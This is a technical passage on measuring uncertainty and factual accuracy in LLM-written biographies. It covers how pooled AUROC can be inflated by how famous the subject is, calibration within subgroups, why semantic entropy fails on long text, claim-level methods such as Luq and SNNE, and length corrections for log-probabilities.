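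The size of the improvement is hard to say because the result depends heavily on the grader. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tested six models on the 183 people from FActScore and found a factual precision of only 6% to 14%, including 13.3% for GPT-4o mini. It checked claims against passages retrieved from Wikipedia, which yielded about 11 reference facts per person, while GPT-4o mini wrote 2.5 claims for each of those facts. Most of the claims were labeled "not supported", and a smaller share contradicted the evidence. OpenAI's grader could search the whole web for each claim. GPT-4o mini is a weaker model than GPT-4o, but the difference in evidence probably explains most of the gap between 13% supported in *Beyond Precision* and 5.6% wrong with OpenAI's grader.

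Even at OpenAI's low error rates, many biographies would still mix true and false claims. If a biography has 40 claims and each has a 3.7% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − 0.963⁴⁰ = 0.78

At an error rate of 1.0%, the expected share of biographies with at least one error is 0.33. The true share is probably lower, because real errors cluster in biographies of obscure people. But the typical flawed biography now has a few false claims among dozens of true ones.

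### Calling a whole biography right or wrong

An AUROC for whole biographies depends on what counts as a correct biography. Under the strictest rule, a single false claim makes the whole text incorrect, and nearly every biography that 2023 chatbots wrote would fail. Even at ChatGPT's best precision of 80%, a biography with 35 independent claims would be fully correct about once in 2,500 attempts, which leaves almost no correct texts to distinguish from incorrect ones using an uncertainty score.

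Under a looser rule, a biography counts as correct if its share of true claims exceeds a cut-off. The measured accuracy of the uncertainty score then depends on that cut-off, as four invented biographies show.

| Biography | Share of true claims | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Changing the cut-off changes the AUROC, even though the biographies and their confidence values stay the same. At a cut-off of 0.8, only A is correct. Its confidence is higher than D's but lower than B's and C's, so the AUROC is 1/3, which is worse than chance. At a cut-off of 0.6, B is also correct, and three of the four pairs of correct and incorrect biographies are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. At a cut-off of 0.3, only D is incorrect, and it has the lowest confidence, so the AUROC is 1.

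One way to make the label less arbitrary is to base it on severity. OpenAI found that on ordinary ChatGPT requests, GPT-5's reasoning version gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major factual error than o3 did. Its share of claims with any error was 65% lower. Responses with a major error are worth catching, but someone has to decide what counts as major. OpenAI's automatic grader and its human reviewers agreed on only 75% of claims even when they judged just whether a claim was correct.

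Researchers can avoid the cut-off by grading each biography with its factual precision and computing the PRR. An uncertainty score then does well if it predicts the share of true claims. But even a perfect prediction doesn't tell a reader which claims are false. Suppose a reader knows that exactly three of the 30 claims in a biography are false and checks the claims in random order. On average, the reader would need to check about 23 claims to find all three. A reader who didn't know the number would need to check all 30.

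### Sixty claims and two confidence values

The remaining option is to label every claim separately but assign each one the confidence score of the whole biography. This looks like claim-level evaluation and can produce a high AUROC.

A biography of a famous person and one of an obscure person might each contain 30 claims. In the famous person's biography, 27 claims are true and 3 are false. In the obscure person's, 6 are true and 24 are false. Each claim about the famous person gets a confidence of 0.9, and each claim about the obscure person gets 0.2.

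A pooled ranking puts all 60 claims in one list. The list has 27 + 6 = 33 true claims and 3 + 24 = 27 false ones, which makes 33 × 27 = 891 pairs of a true claim and a false one. A pair with tied confidence counts as ½, since breaking the tie at random would rank the true claim higher half the time.

| True claim about | False claim about | Number of pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person | Obscure person | 27 × 24 = 648 | Right |
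| Famous person | Famous person | 27 × 3 = 81 | Tied |
| Obscure person | Obscure person | 6 × 24 = 144 | Tied |
| Obscure person | Famous person | 6 × 3 = 18 | Wrong |

The pooled AUROC is therefore

(648 + ½ × 81 + ½ × 144) ÷ 891 = 760.5 ÷ 891 = 0.85

A within-response ranking uses only pairs of claims from the same biography. All 81 pairs for the famous person and all 144 for the obscure person are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 for both biographies. The score can't separate true claims from false ones within either biography, yet its pooled AUROC is higher than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on sentence-length answers.

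The 0.85 comes entirely from knowing which of the two people is better documented. A count of page views would do equally well without using the text or the model.

Calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either. In the famous person's biography, 27 of 30 claims (90%) are true, and the claims have a confidence of 0.9. In the other, 6 of 30 (20%) are true, and the claims have a confidence of 0.2. Confidence matches accuracy in both biographies, so the calibration error is zero.

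Larger datasets make the problem harder to notice. With two biographies, 225 of the 891 pairs, or 25%, compare claims from the same text. With 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones, each with the same numbers of true and false claims as before, only 11,250 of the 2,227,500 pairs, about 0.5%, do so. The pooled AUROC stays at 0.85 if the confidence values stay the same. In a study of a hundred or more people, the pooled AUROC can therefore depend almost entirely on comparisons between claims from different biographies.

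Scores that do vary from claim to claim can have the same advantage to a lesser degree. Suppose a method scores each claim by the share of other sampled biographies that support it. If the model's samples about obscure people disagree on nearly everything, claims about them will all score lower than claims about famous people. The method's pooled AUROC will then depend partly on how well it separates true from false claims within a biography and partly on how well it separates famous people from obscure ones, and the single figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

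A pooled ranking can also make a score look worse than it is. If the confidence values are changed so that the famous person's true claims get 0.5 and the false ones 0.4, while the obscure person's true claims get 0.9 and the false ones 0.8, every true claim ranks above every false one within each biography, and the within-response AUROC is 1. But the 648 pairs that used to be right are now wrong, and the pooled AUROC falls to 243 ÷ 891, or 0.27. This score would work well for a reader who wanted the doubtful claims in one biography underlined, but not for an editor with time to check only 20 of the 60 claims.

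A pooled ranking suits an editor who has to choose which claims to check across many texts, and it makes sense for that editor to start with the obscure people. Differences between people don't help someone reading a single biography, who needs a ranking of the claims within it. Studies of claim-level scores should report figures for both rankings, and ideally compare the pooled figure with a baseline that uses only the person's fame.

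Within-response AUROC can't be calculated for a biography with no false claims, because it compares pairs of true and false claims. If each biography had 40 independent claims and the error rate were 1%, two-thirds of biographies would drop out of the calculation, and most of the rest would have only one false claim. Studies therefore need more biographies to measure this kind of ranking when the model is more accurate.

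### Calibration that holds only on average

A method can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about obscure people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method gives 1,000 claims a confidence of 0.7. Of the 900 claims about well-documented people, 75% are true, and of the 100 about obscure people, 25% are true. That makes 675 + 25 = 700 true claims, so a confidence of 0.7 is right on average, but it is 0.45 too high for the claims about obscure people.

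Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested for this using 8,541 people from a dataset of real Google queries. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each write a biography of every person, then used an automated version of FActScore's procedure to split the biographies into claims and label them.

They formed subgroups from Wikidata attributes, including sex or gender, nationality by world region, whether the person plays professional sport, and whether the person has an entry in the film database IMDb. Another attribute was the number of properties Wikidata lists for the person, from low to very high, which is a rough measure of how well documented the person is. Taking every attribute value and every combination of two gave 77 overlapping groups.

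The researchers computed three confidence scores for each claim: the share of additional biographies of the same person that contain the claim, P(True), and a verbalized confidence in which the model rates the claim from 1 to 5. They then rescaled the scores to match observed accuracy, fitting the rescaling on 80% of the people and testing it on the other 20%. Platt scaling, a standard rescaling method, fits a logistic curve that turns a raw score into a probability.

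The error measure is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over confidence levels. For Llama's biographies and the score based on additional samples, Platt scaling reduced this error from 0.323 to 0.00022 across all people. In the worst of the 77 groups, the error was 0.058, about 263 times as high. The square roots of these errors give the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, which was about 1.5 percentage points overall and about 24 points in the worst group. Mistral's biographies gave a similar result, with a ratio of 198.

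The results for verbalized confidence show even more clearly that an average can mislead. For Llama, Platt scaling reduced the overall squared error by a factor of more than 100, from 0.016 to 0.00013, but the error in the worst group barely changed, going from 0.066 to 0.067.

The sample-based score did worst on people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. Other groups with large errors also combined few properties with another trait, such as being female or having an IMDb entry. Sex alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because the typical gap for women without an IMDb entry was only about 3 points. Liu and Wu suggest that the method fails for people who have little written about them on the internet, and so presumably in the training data. But athletes with few properties had a typical gap of about 5 points, far smaller than that of non-athletes with few properties.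 The researchers don't explain why, but perhaps biographies of athletes are more predictable.

Squared errors also don't show whether the confidence was too high or too low. It was probably too high for obscure people, since factual precision is lower for them, but these figures can't confirm that.

Liu and Wu could repair most of the damage by telling the rescaling method which groups a person belongs to. Their best version adds a term for each group to the logistic regression:

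adjusted score = λ₀ + λ₁ × original score + the sum of λ_g over the person's groups

The logistic curve then converts this into a probability. For Llama and the sample-based score, the typical gap in the worst group fell from 24 points to 8, and the overall error also fell slightly. The method requires the attributes of every person in advance, and it can correct only for groups that someone has defined.

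All claims in a biography are about the same person, so they get the same group terms. If λ₁ is positive, the adjustment therefore moves their scores up or down together without changing their order. It can improve calibration and the pooled AUROC, but it leaves the within-response AUROC unchanged.

### Deciding whether to show the text at all

One argument for response-level scores is that many systems only have to show or withhold a whole text. A single number is enough for that, even if it doesn't identify which claims are false. ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, for example, declined to write some of the biographies in 2023.

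The reply works well for the two invented biographies. Withholding the obscure person's biography removes 24 of the 27 false claims and only 6 of the 33 true ones. The ties within each biography don't matter, because the system never has to choose between claims in the same text.

Estimating the share of true claims is also easier than judging each claim, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.5. If seven claims in each set are true, the average confidence of 0.7 equals the share of true claims, even though confidence is 0.2 too high in the first set and 0.2 too low in the second.

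*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports this pattern for model-written biographies of 500 people. The most reliable score was again the share of additional samples that support a claim. For Llama 3 8B, the calibration error was 10.0 percentage points for single claims and 5.6 for whole responses. For Mistral 7B, it was 13.7 and 8.5. Systems that need only a response-level estimate can therefore rely on it somewhat more than the claim-level results suggest.

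But in the same experiments, computing that estimate from the whole response worked less well than building it from claim scores. For Llama 3 8B, the claim-based estimate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with factual precision, while semantic entropy over entire responses had 0.42. A system that only decides whether to show a text may still do better if it scores the claims first, though this requires splitting every response and checking each claim against the samples.

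As models improve, withholding a biography also discards more true claims for each false one it removes. At GPT-5's error rate of 3.7%, a biography of 40 claims contains about 1.5 false ones on average, so withholding it would discard more than 38 true claims. Choosing whether to show or withhold a whole text makes the most sense when errors are concentrated in a few bad texts, as they were for the obscure people in FActScore, and the least sense when a mostly accurate text has one wrong date.

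A compromise is to delete the doubtful claims and show the rest. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled biographies to set a confidence threshold for deletion so that in, for example, 90% of new biographies, every remaining claim is true. If no claim reaches the threshold, the system shows nothing. Deleting individual claims requires scores that differ between claims in the same biography, because with one score for the whole text the system could only keep all the claims or none.

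The 90% is an average over people, so it has the same weakness as average calibration. Liu and Wu found that the standard method met its target over the whole dataset, but in some settings missed it by an average of about 10 percentage points across the subgroups. Adding the group information also helped, though less than it had helped calibration. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) compares the same standard method with one that adapts the threshold to the person, and plots the results against views of each person's Wikipedia page. The standard method's reliability varied with popularity, while the adaptive method's stayed close to the target. The adaptive method kept more claims about people with many page views and fewer claims about people with few views, which suggests that the standard method's single threshold was too strict for well-known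 people and too lenient for obscure ones.

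## Comparing sampled biographies by meaning

Semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of samples that mean the same thing, works on trivia because two answers to a question like who wrote a book either name the same author or don't. Two biographies can match in 29 claims and differ in one, and the method still has to classify them as the same or different in meaning. Depending on the comparison rule, nearly every pair counts as different or nearly every pair counts as similar.

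### Agreement on thirty claims at once

Because grouping requires entailment in both directions, two biographies must agree on every claim to share a group. Suppose that all samples about a person cover the same 30 points (birthplace, school and so on), and that any two samples agree on each point with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all 30 is

0.9³⁰ = 0.042

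Ten samples make 45 pairs, of which about two match on average, so the samples form eight or nine groups. With nine groups, one of which holds two biographies, the entropy is 2.16. That is 94% of the maximum, ln 10 or 2.30, which occurs when each biography is in its own group. The entropy is this high even though the model's samples agree about the person nine times out of ten.

A high value is a problem because it is already near the maximum, so it can barely rise further for people the model knows less about.

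| Agreement on each claim | Chance of agreeing on all 30 | Matching pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.042 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.0012 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | one in a billion | 0 |

Semantic entropy can still distinguish between the people in the top three rows. But at both 0.80 and 0.50 it almost always finds ten groups and returns 2.30, even though the biographies at 0.50 probably contain far more errors.

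This arithmetic is too pessimistic in assuming that disagreements are independent. If a sample gets the person's profession wrong, most of its other claims will be different too, so disagreements are concentrated in some pairs of samples while other pairs agree fully. But the arithmetic is too optimistic in assuming that all samples cover the same points, because each sample can mention different facts. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses simulated texts that each list M hobbies out of N, where two texts mean the same only if they list the same hobbies, in any order. The number of possible meanings is then the number of ways to choose M items from N. If a biography mentions ten of 30 true facts about a person, there are about 30 million possible selections, all of them correct.

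The same paper proves that its entropy estimate approaches the true value when the number of meanings grows more slowly than the number of samples. Biographies are unlikely to meet that condition, since almost every new sample contains a new selection of facts. Drawing more samples mainly raises the maximum possible entropy. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which still uses the two-way rule, divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples so that the maximum is always 1. This puts scores from five and ten samples on the same scale, but it can't distinguish between prompts that have all reached the maximum.

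Longer answers don't always have this problem, as the image questions in the tests by Seifi and colleagues showed. A full answer to a question about a picture may still depend on one or two facts, but a request for a biography has no single answer for samples to agree on.

### When all the biographies look alike

*Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite problem, that earlier methods gave unexpectedly high similarity for all pairs of responses when applied to texts of hundreds of words.

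Their examples include three samples each about the actors Chadwick Boseman and Jonathan Haagensen, all written by the model Yi-34B-Chat. The Boseman samples agree on most points. The Haagensen samples give three different birth dates, and he is Danish in one and Brazilian in the other two. The earlier methods assigned low uncertainty to both sets.

The Haagensen texts are similar overall. Each begins with a birth date, moves from modelling to acting, lists television roles and ends with praise. The prompt encouraged this by asking for birth, career, awards and impact in a fixed order. A measure of overall similarity picks up this shared pattern, while a wrong nationality changes only a few words.

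Strict two-way entailment would fail on the Boseman samples instead. One has him born in 1976 and the other two in 1977, which is enough to keep the first out of their group. (All three say he died in August 2020 at the age of 43, which fits only 1976.)

So the failure depends on the comparison rule. The table shows how four rules would treat two pairs of biographies if the program applied them correctly.

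| Rule | Both true, but with different facts | Identical except for one date |
|---|---|---|
| Each must follow from the other | Different | Different |
| Neither may contradict the other | Same | Different |
| Full credit for entailment, half for neutral | About 0.5 | About 0 |
| Similarity of wording or of embeddings | High | Very high |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and texts on the same topic tend to have similar ones. The rule in the bottom row makes all biographies look alike. It even gives the pair with a real conflict a higher similarity than the pair without one.

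In the top row, all the biographies look different because strict grouping counts a neutral verdict (neither entailment nor contradiction) as a mismatch, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains.

Accepting every pair without a contradiction solves that problem, but Zhang and colleagues object that a response can avoid contradicting another by being irrelevant to it. The half-credit rule comes from *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to compare short answers. On biographies, the rule would give most pairs that don't conflict a similarity near 0.5, whether they shared two facts or twenty. For long outputs, *SeSE* drops the rule and checks single claims against whole responses.

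### Entailment models and long inputs

The table assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes, but the usual classifiers were trained on pairs of sentences. Most of these studies use DeBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, in which each pair has one label. Given two biographies, the model has to reduce dozens of relations between claims to one label. One text may support six of the other's claims, contradict one and not address the rest. Logically, the pair is a contradiction, but few training examples resemble it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) also cites the difficulty of judging entailment between long answers as a reason why short-answer methods don't carry over.

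Zhang and colleagues shorten one of the two inputs. Their score, Luq, splits a biography into sentences and has DeBERTa judge each sentence against each of the other samples:

support = p(entailment) ÷ (p(entailment) + p(contradiction))

The score is 1 minus the average support across all sentences and samples, with each sample used in turn as the text being tested. Two biographies that agree on nine sentences out of ten have an average support of about 0.9, whereas grouping would give them 0.

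Because the formula leaves out the neutral verdict, its score for a sentence that the other sample doesn't address depends on the little probability left for entailment and contradiction. Suppose a sample never mentions Orwell's years in Burma, and the classifier gives a sentence about them 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. The formula returns a support of 0.67, but would return 0.33 if the two small values were swapped. Zhang and colleagues say they measure entailment rather than contradiction so that irrelevant text won't count as agreement. But without the neutral class, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the choice makes no difference.

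A variant, Luq-Pair, compares each sentence with every individual sentence of the other sample, rather than with the whole sample, and keeps the best match. For ten samples of ten sentences each, checking one biography this way takes 1,000 judgments instead of 100. The correlation with factual precision improved for all six models tested, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers attribute the gain to better judgments on shorter texts, though picking the best match also changes the score. When the statement being checked is a single sentence, the length of the text it is checked against seems to matter fairly little.

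Splitting sentences into claims improved the correlation by 0.02 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues note that part of that gain may be an artefact, because ChatGPT split the sentences both for their score and for the factual precision they compared it with.

### Ten scores on 500 biographies

The main experiment used 500 people from the FActScore data and six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Yi-34B-Chat, Tulu-2-70B and Vicuna-33B. These models are no longer current, but few other tests compare so many scores on the same biographies. Each model's responses averaged between 206 and 307 words and between 36 and 52 claims. The researchers used the automated version of FActScore to measure the factual precision of each model's first response, then computed how strongly that precision correlated with each uncertainty score. A perfect uncertainty score would have a correlation of −1.

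| Pearson correlation | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | Yi | Tulu | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | | | | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Entropy without grouping | | | | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | | | | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.59 |
| Number of groups | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.53 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Eccentricity | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
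| Degree Matrix | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| SumEigV | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| Lexical similarity | −0.45 | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| SelfCheckNLI | −0.53 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Luq | −0.60 | −0.71 | −0.85 | −0.74 | −0.78 | −0.72 |

The three scores in the top rows require token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues ran them only on the open models. SelfCheckNLI, an earlier method, checks single sentences against samples as Luq does, but only sentences from the main response. It comes close to Luq for every model, so most of Luq's advantage seems to come from checking single sentences.

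Semantic entropy did better than expected from the arithmetic above, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.59. One reason could be that this version uses token probabilities. When every sample forms its own group, its value is the entropy of the samples without grouping, which can differ from ln 10. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the entropy without grouping had weaker correlations for all three models. The grouping must have added some information, so the samples can't have formed ten separate groups for every person.

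The number of groups alone was a poor guide for every model except Gemini. Either failure would produce this result, since a count that is nearly always ten or nearly always one is useless.

The results for lexical similarity are harder to reconcile with the claim that all long texts look alike. Zhang and colleagues computed it between whole responses using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Yet it reached −0.70 for Yi, and for four of the six models it was the best of the scores that don't check sentences. The similarities may all be high, but they must still differ from person to person in a useful way. A ranking needs only those differences, which a fixed threshold for "same meaning" would lose.

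Three people annotated 50 of Yi's biographies to check FActScore's grades, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with those grades. Luq had a correlation of −0.69 with the human ratings and lexical similarity had one of −0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 texts.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 180 diseases with two of the models. Luq again had the strongest correlation, at −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and −0.71 for Yi. On Yi's texts, semantic entropy scored −0.53 and sequence probability −0.20, about the same as on biographies. The pattern therefore isn't limited to biographies, although the disease articles also came from Wikipedia and were graded the same way.

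### Fame in the correlations

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the people by FActScore's five levels of fame. Biographies of more famous people generally had higher factual precision and lower Luq uncertainty, so the correlations in the table may partly reflect fame. Correlations within each level would show how well the uncertainty scores track factual precision among similarly famous people.

The source of the correlation matters less for a system that only decides whether to answer. When each model declined the 15% of requests with the highest Luq uncertainty, the average factual precision of the remaining biographies rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-3.5 and from 43% to 48% for Vicuna. The other three models tested this way gained between six and seven points.

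They also used the scores to choose among the biographies Tulu, Gemini and Vicuna wrote for each person, taking the one with the lowest uncertainty. Selecting by Luq raised the average precision to 53%, compared with 47% for Tulu alone, where a refusal counts as zero. Selecting by eccentricity lowered it to 43%. A weak score can thus be worse than none, because it can replace the better model's text with a less accurate one.

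### Why GPT-4 was harder

GPT-4 had the highest factual precision, 81%, and the weakest correlation with Luq. SelfCheckNLI, Degree Matrix and the number of groups also had their weakest correlations on GPT-4. But lexical similarity did worse on Vicuna than on GPT-4, and eccentricity did worse on three other models.

A narrow range of precision may account for much of this. GPT-4 declined about 13% of the requests, including roughly 25% of those about rare people and 30% of those about very rare ones, while the other models answered nearly everything. The biographies it did write are close together in precision, and with less variation to predict, the same amount of noise lowers the correlation. If the uncertainty score is otherwise equally good, the expected correlation is

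r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation over the wide range and u is the narrow spread of precision divided by the wide one, both as standard deviations. Yi's correlation for Luq was 0.74, leaving out the sign. If GPT-4's spread were 68% of Yi's, the formula would give 0.60, exactly what GPT-4 had.

That value of u was chosen to fit, but the other rows can roughly test it. From Yi's figures, it predicts 0.56 for SelfCheckNLI and 0.36 for SumEigV, close to GPT-4's 0.53 and 0.37. For Degree Matrix it predicts 0.28, but GPT-4 had only 0.04. A narrower range could therefore explain GPT-4's results for the better scores, but not its low result for Degree Matrix. GPT-4 may also repeat some of its remaining errors in every sample. Running all six models on only the people GPT-4 agreed to write about would show how much its refusals contribute.

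Zhang and colleagues don't consider the weaker result a serious problem, because an external score is more useful for less accurate models that can't express doubt. That argument was stronger in 2024, because newer models get far more of their claims right, and a score that works best on a mixture of good and terrible biographies is less useful for them.

### Long sentences are enough to cause trouble

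Grouping answers by meaning can stop being useful well before they reach the length of a biography. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) studied answers of one sentence or less. When Llama-3.1-8B answered general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset, the number of groups among ten samples rose with the average length of the answers (rank correlation 0.83). These answers ranged from one or two words to about 14.

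As the number of groups approaches the number of samples, discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the group sizes, approaches a constant. The version with token probabilities approaches the entropy without grouping. Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that skips the grouping:

SNNE = −(1/n) × Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) ÷ τ)

Here f is the similarity between two answers, by default their word overlap, and τ is a constant that the researchers usually set to 1. Suppose ten samples all fall into different groups. SNNE is −3.21 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9, and −2.54 if every pair has a similarity of 0.1. The higher value means more uncertainty. Discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 in both cases.

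The researchers compared the scores on five sets of questions, two summarization tasks and two translation tasks. They used BERTScore to grade the summaries and translations. The table gives the averages for Phi-3-mini.

| Phi-3-mini | Questions (AUROC) | Summaries (PRR) | Translations (PRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without grouping | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
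| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SNNE | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Grouping by meaning improves on plain entropy for questions but makes the score slightly worse for summaries and translations. When summaries are graded with ROUGE-L, the PRRs are lower but in the same order, at 0.14 for semantic entropy, 0.17 for plain entropy and 0.26 for SNNE.

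The evidence that length itself weakens semantic entropy on questions is weaker. Newer models write longer answers, averaging 4.1 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3 for Llama2-7B, but semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 on both. From Llama2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, entropy without grouping rose from 0.73 to 0.79, matching semantic entropy, and SNNE rose from 0.80 to 0.83. Within SQuAD, SNNE's lead over semantic entropy was largest on questions whose answers formed many groups.

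SNNE may also benefit from using word overlap to measure similarity, because the grades for the questions and some of the grades for the summaries depend on shared words too. When Nguyen and colleagues used embeddings or an entailment model instead, the PRR on summaries fell from 0.64 to between 0.56 and 0.57, still well above semantic entropy's 0.36. Some of these summaries were very short, because one of the two summarization tasks was writing email subject lines. LM-Polygraph's results for one-sentence news summaries were also more favorable to semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test answers of several sentences. For those, they suggest applying their score one sentence at a time within a method like Luq.

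### Asking questions about each claim

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy for biographies in the 2024 paper that made the method widely known. They had GPT-4 write biographies, averaging 442 characters, of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers checked each claim by hand and found 45 false.

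The simplest adaptation is to have the model rewrite each sentence several times, given the text before it, and compute the entropy over the new versions. This fails because one version may describe the person's family and another their profession. The entropy then includes the model's uncertainty about which fact to state next, so it doesn't show whether the model is uncertain about the facts themselves.

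Their procedure therefore turns each claim back into a short-answer question:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The procedure groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
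5. The claim's uncertainty is the average over its six questions.

For the false claim in the invented Orwell biography, one question might be where he studied after Eton. If the three new answers are "Oxford", "Cambridge" and "he didn't go to university", the original claim is grouped with "Oxford". The three groups then contain 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of the answers, and the entropy is 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. For the year of his death, all four answers would probably agree and the entropy would be 0.

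Farquhar and colleagues also loosened the comparison rule, so that two answers count as the same if at least one follows from the other and neither contradicts the other. This fixes their earlier error with the television service's launch date. They used DeBERTa to make these judgments and attribute its good performance to the claims and answers both being short.

The looser rule also has a weakness, because its groups may depend on the order of the answers. "1922" and "1927" contradict each other, but "the 1920s" follows from both. The grouping algorithm compares a new answer only with the first member of each group. If it still does so under the looser rule, all three answers share a group when "the 1920s" comes first, but "1927" gets its own group when "1922" comes first. Under strict equivalence, the order would make no difference.

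Semantic entropy detected false claims better than two alternatives, both by AUROC and by the accuracy of the claims left after rejecting the doubtful ones. One alternative asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was a version of P(True) that was also given the new answers, though its remaining claims were slightly more accurate than semantic entropy's once more than 20% had been rejected.

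The dataset has only 45 false and 105 true claims. If the AUROC were 0.80, its standard error would be about 0.04 with independent claims, and it is probably larger here because claims from the same biography are not independent. But all 21 people have little coverage, so differences in fame should inflate the pooled AUROC less than they would with the people in FActScore.

Farquhar and colleagues say the questions are the main source of errors, because some miss the point of the claim. GPT-4 is also given the biography up to that point when it answers, so an earlier mistake can affect the new answers. Fan and colleagues ask their questions in a separate session without the text, partly because sampled biographies can repeat the same false story.

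The questions may not be necessary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared a generalized version of the procedure with several simpler ones. Checking whether each sampled response entails the claim worked at least as well as the more complex scores, and it is simpler to run. For a biography of 30 claims, it takes ten further samples and 300 entailment judgments, while asking six questions per claim and sampling three answers to each would require 540 new answers before any comparison begins.

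## Correcting scores for length

Checking every claim in a biography against ten more samples takes far more computation than writing the biography. Scores based on token probabilities use only numbers the model has already produced, so researchers have tried to make them work on long text by correcting for length. The two simplest scores, the sum and the average of a text's log-probabilities, fail on long text for different reasons.

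### One wrong token in 10 or in 150

Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and each wrong token a probability of 0.1. Since ln 0.9 is −0.105 and ln 0.1 is −2.303, replacing one correct token with a wrong one lowers the text's total log-probability by 2.20, whatever the text's length.

| Text | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, no error | −1.05 | −0.105 |
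| 10 tokens, one error | −3.25 | −0.325 |
| 150 tokens, no error | −15.80 | −0.105 |
| 150 tokens, one error | −18.00 | −0.120 |

The correct long text has a sum of −15.8, far below the wrong short answer's −3.25. A system that rejects the lowest sums first would reject every long text before the wrong short answer.

The mean gives the two correct texts the same score, but the error barely changes the long text's score. The wrong token shifts the mean by 0.22 in 10 tokens and by only 0.015 in 150. A correct 150-token text in a slightly less predictable style, with a probability of 0.88 for every token, would have a mean of −0.128 and rank below the text with the error. A correct 10-token answer would rank below the wrong one only if its token probabilities fell to 0.72.

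This dilution occurs because the log-probabilities of ordinary tokens also vary, and a long text has more of these tokens. Averaging is not the cause, since the sum and the mean rank texts of the same length identically. Suppose the log-probabilities of ordinary tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 over 10 tokens and 6.1 over 150, while the error contributes 2.2 at either length. If the sums are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC for telling texts with the error from texts without it is 0.84 at 10 tokens and 0.60 at 150.

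A correction that depends only on length cannot improve those two figures, because it changes all texts of the same length in the same way. It can only make comparisons between short and long texts fairer.

A long text may also contain several errors. Fifteen wrong tokens in 150 lower the mean by 0.22, the same amount as one wrong token in 10. Unlike the sum, which depends on the number of errors, the mean therefore depends on the proportion of tokens that are wrong, which makes it suitable for measuring factual precision.

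### Averages that fall as the text grows

In this example, the mean of a correct text is the same at any length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that holds for real output, using 2,000 random examples from each of ten datasets. Eight datasets are translations into English from Czech, Finnish, French, German, Lithuanian and Russian, and the other two are GSM8K (maths) and XSum (news summaries). The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B, but EuroLLM was used only for translation.

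For each score, they fitted a straight line of uncertainty against output length. They rescaled the lengths first, so the slopes below should be compared by sign and relative size, not read as changes per token.

| Slope of uncertainty against length, Llama 3.1 8B | German to English (2014 set) | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.445 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Perplexity | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
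| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.428 | 0.042 | 0.273 |
| Entropy without grouping, normalized | −0.006 | −0.026 | 0.096 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.219 |

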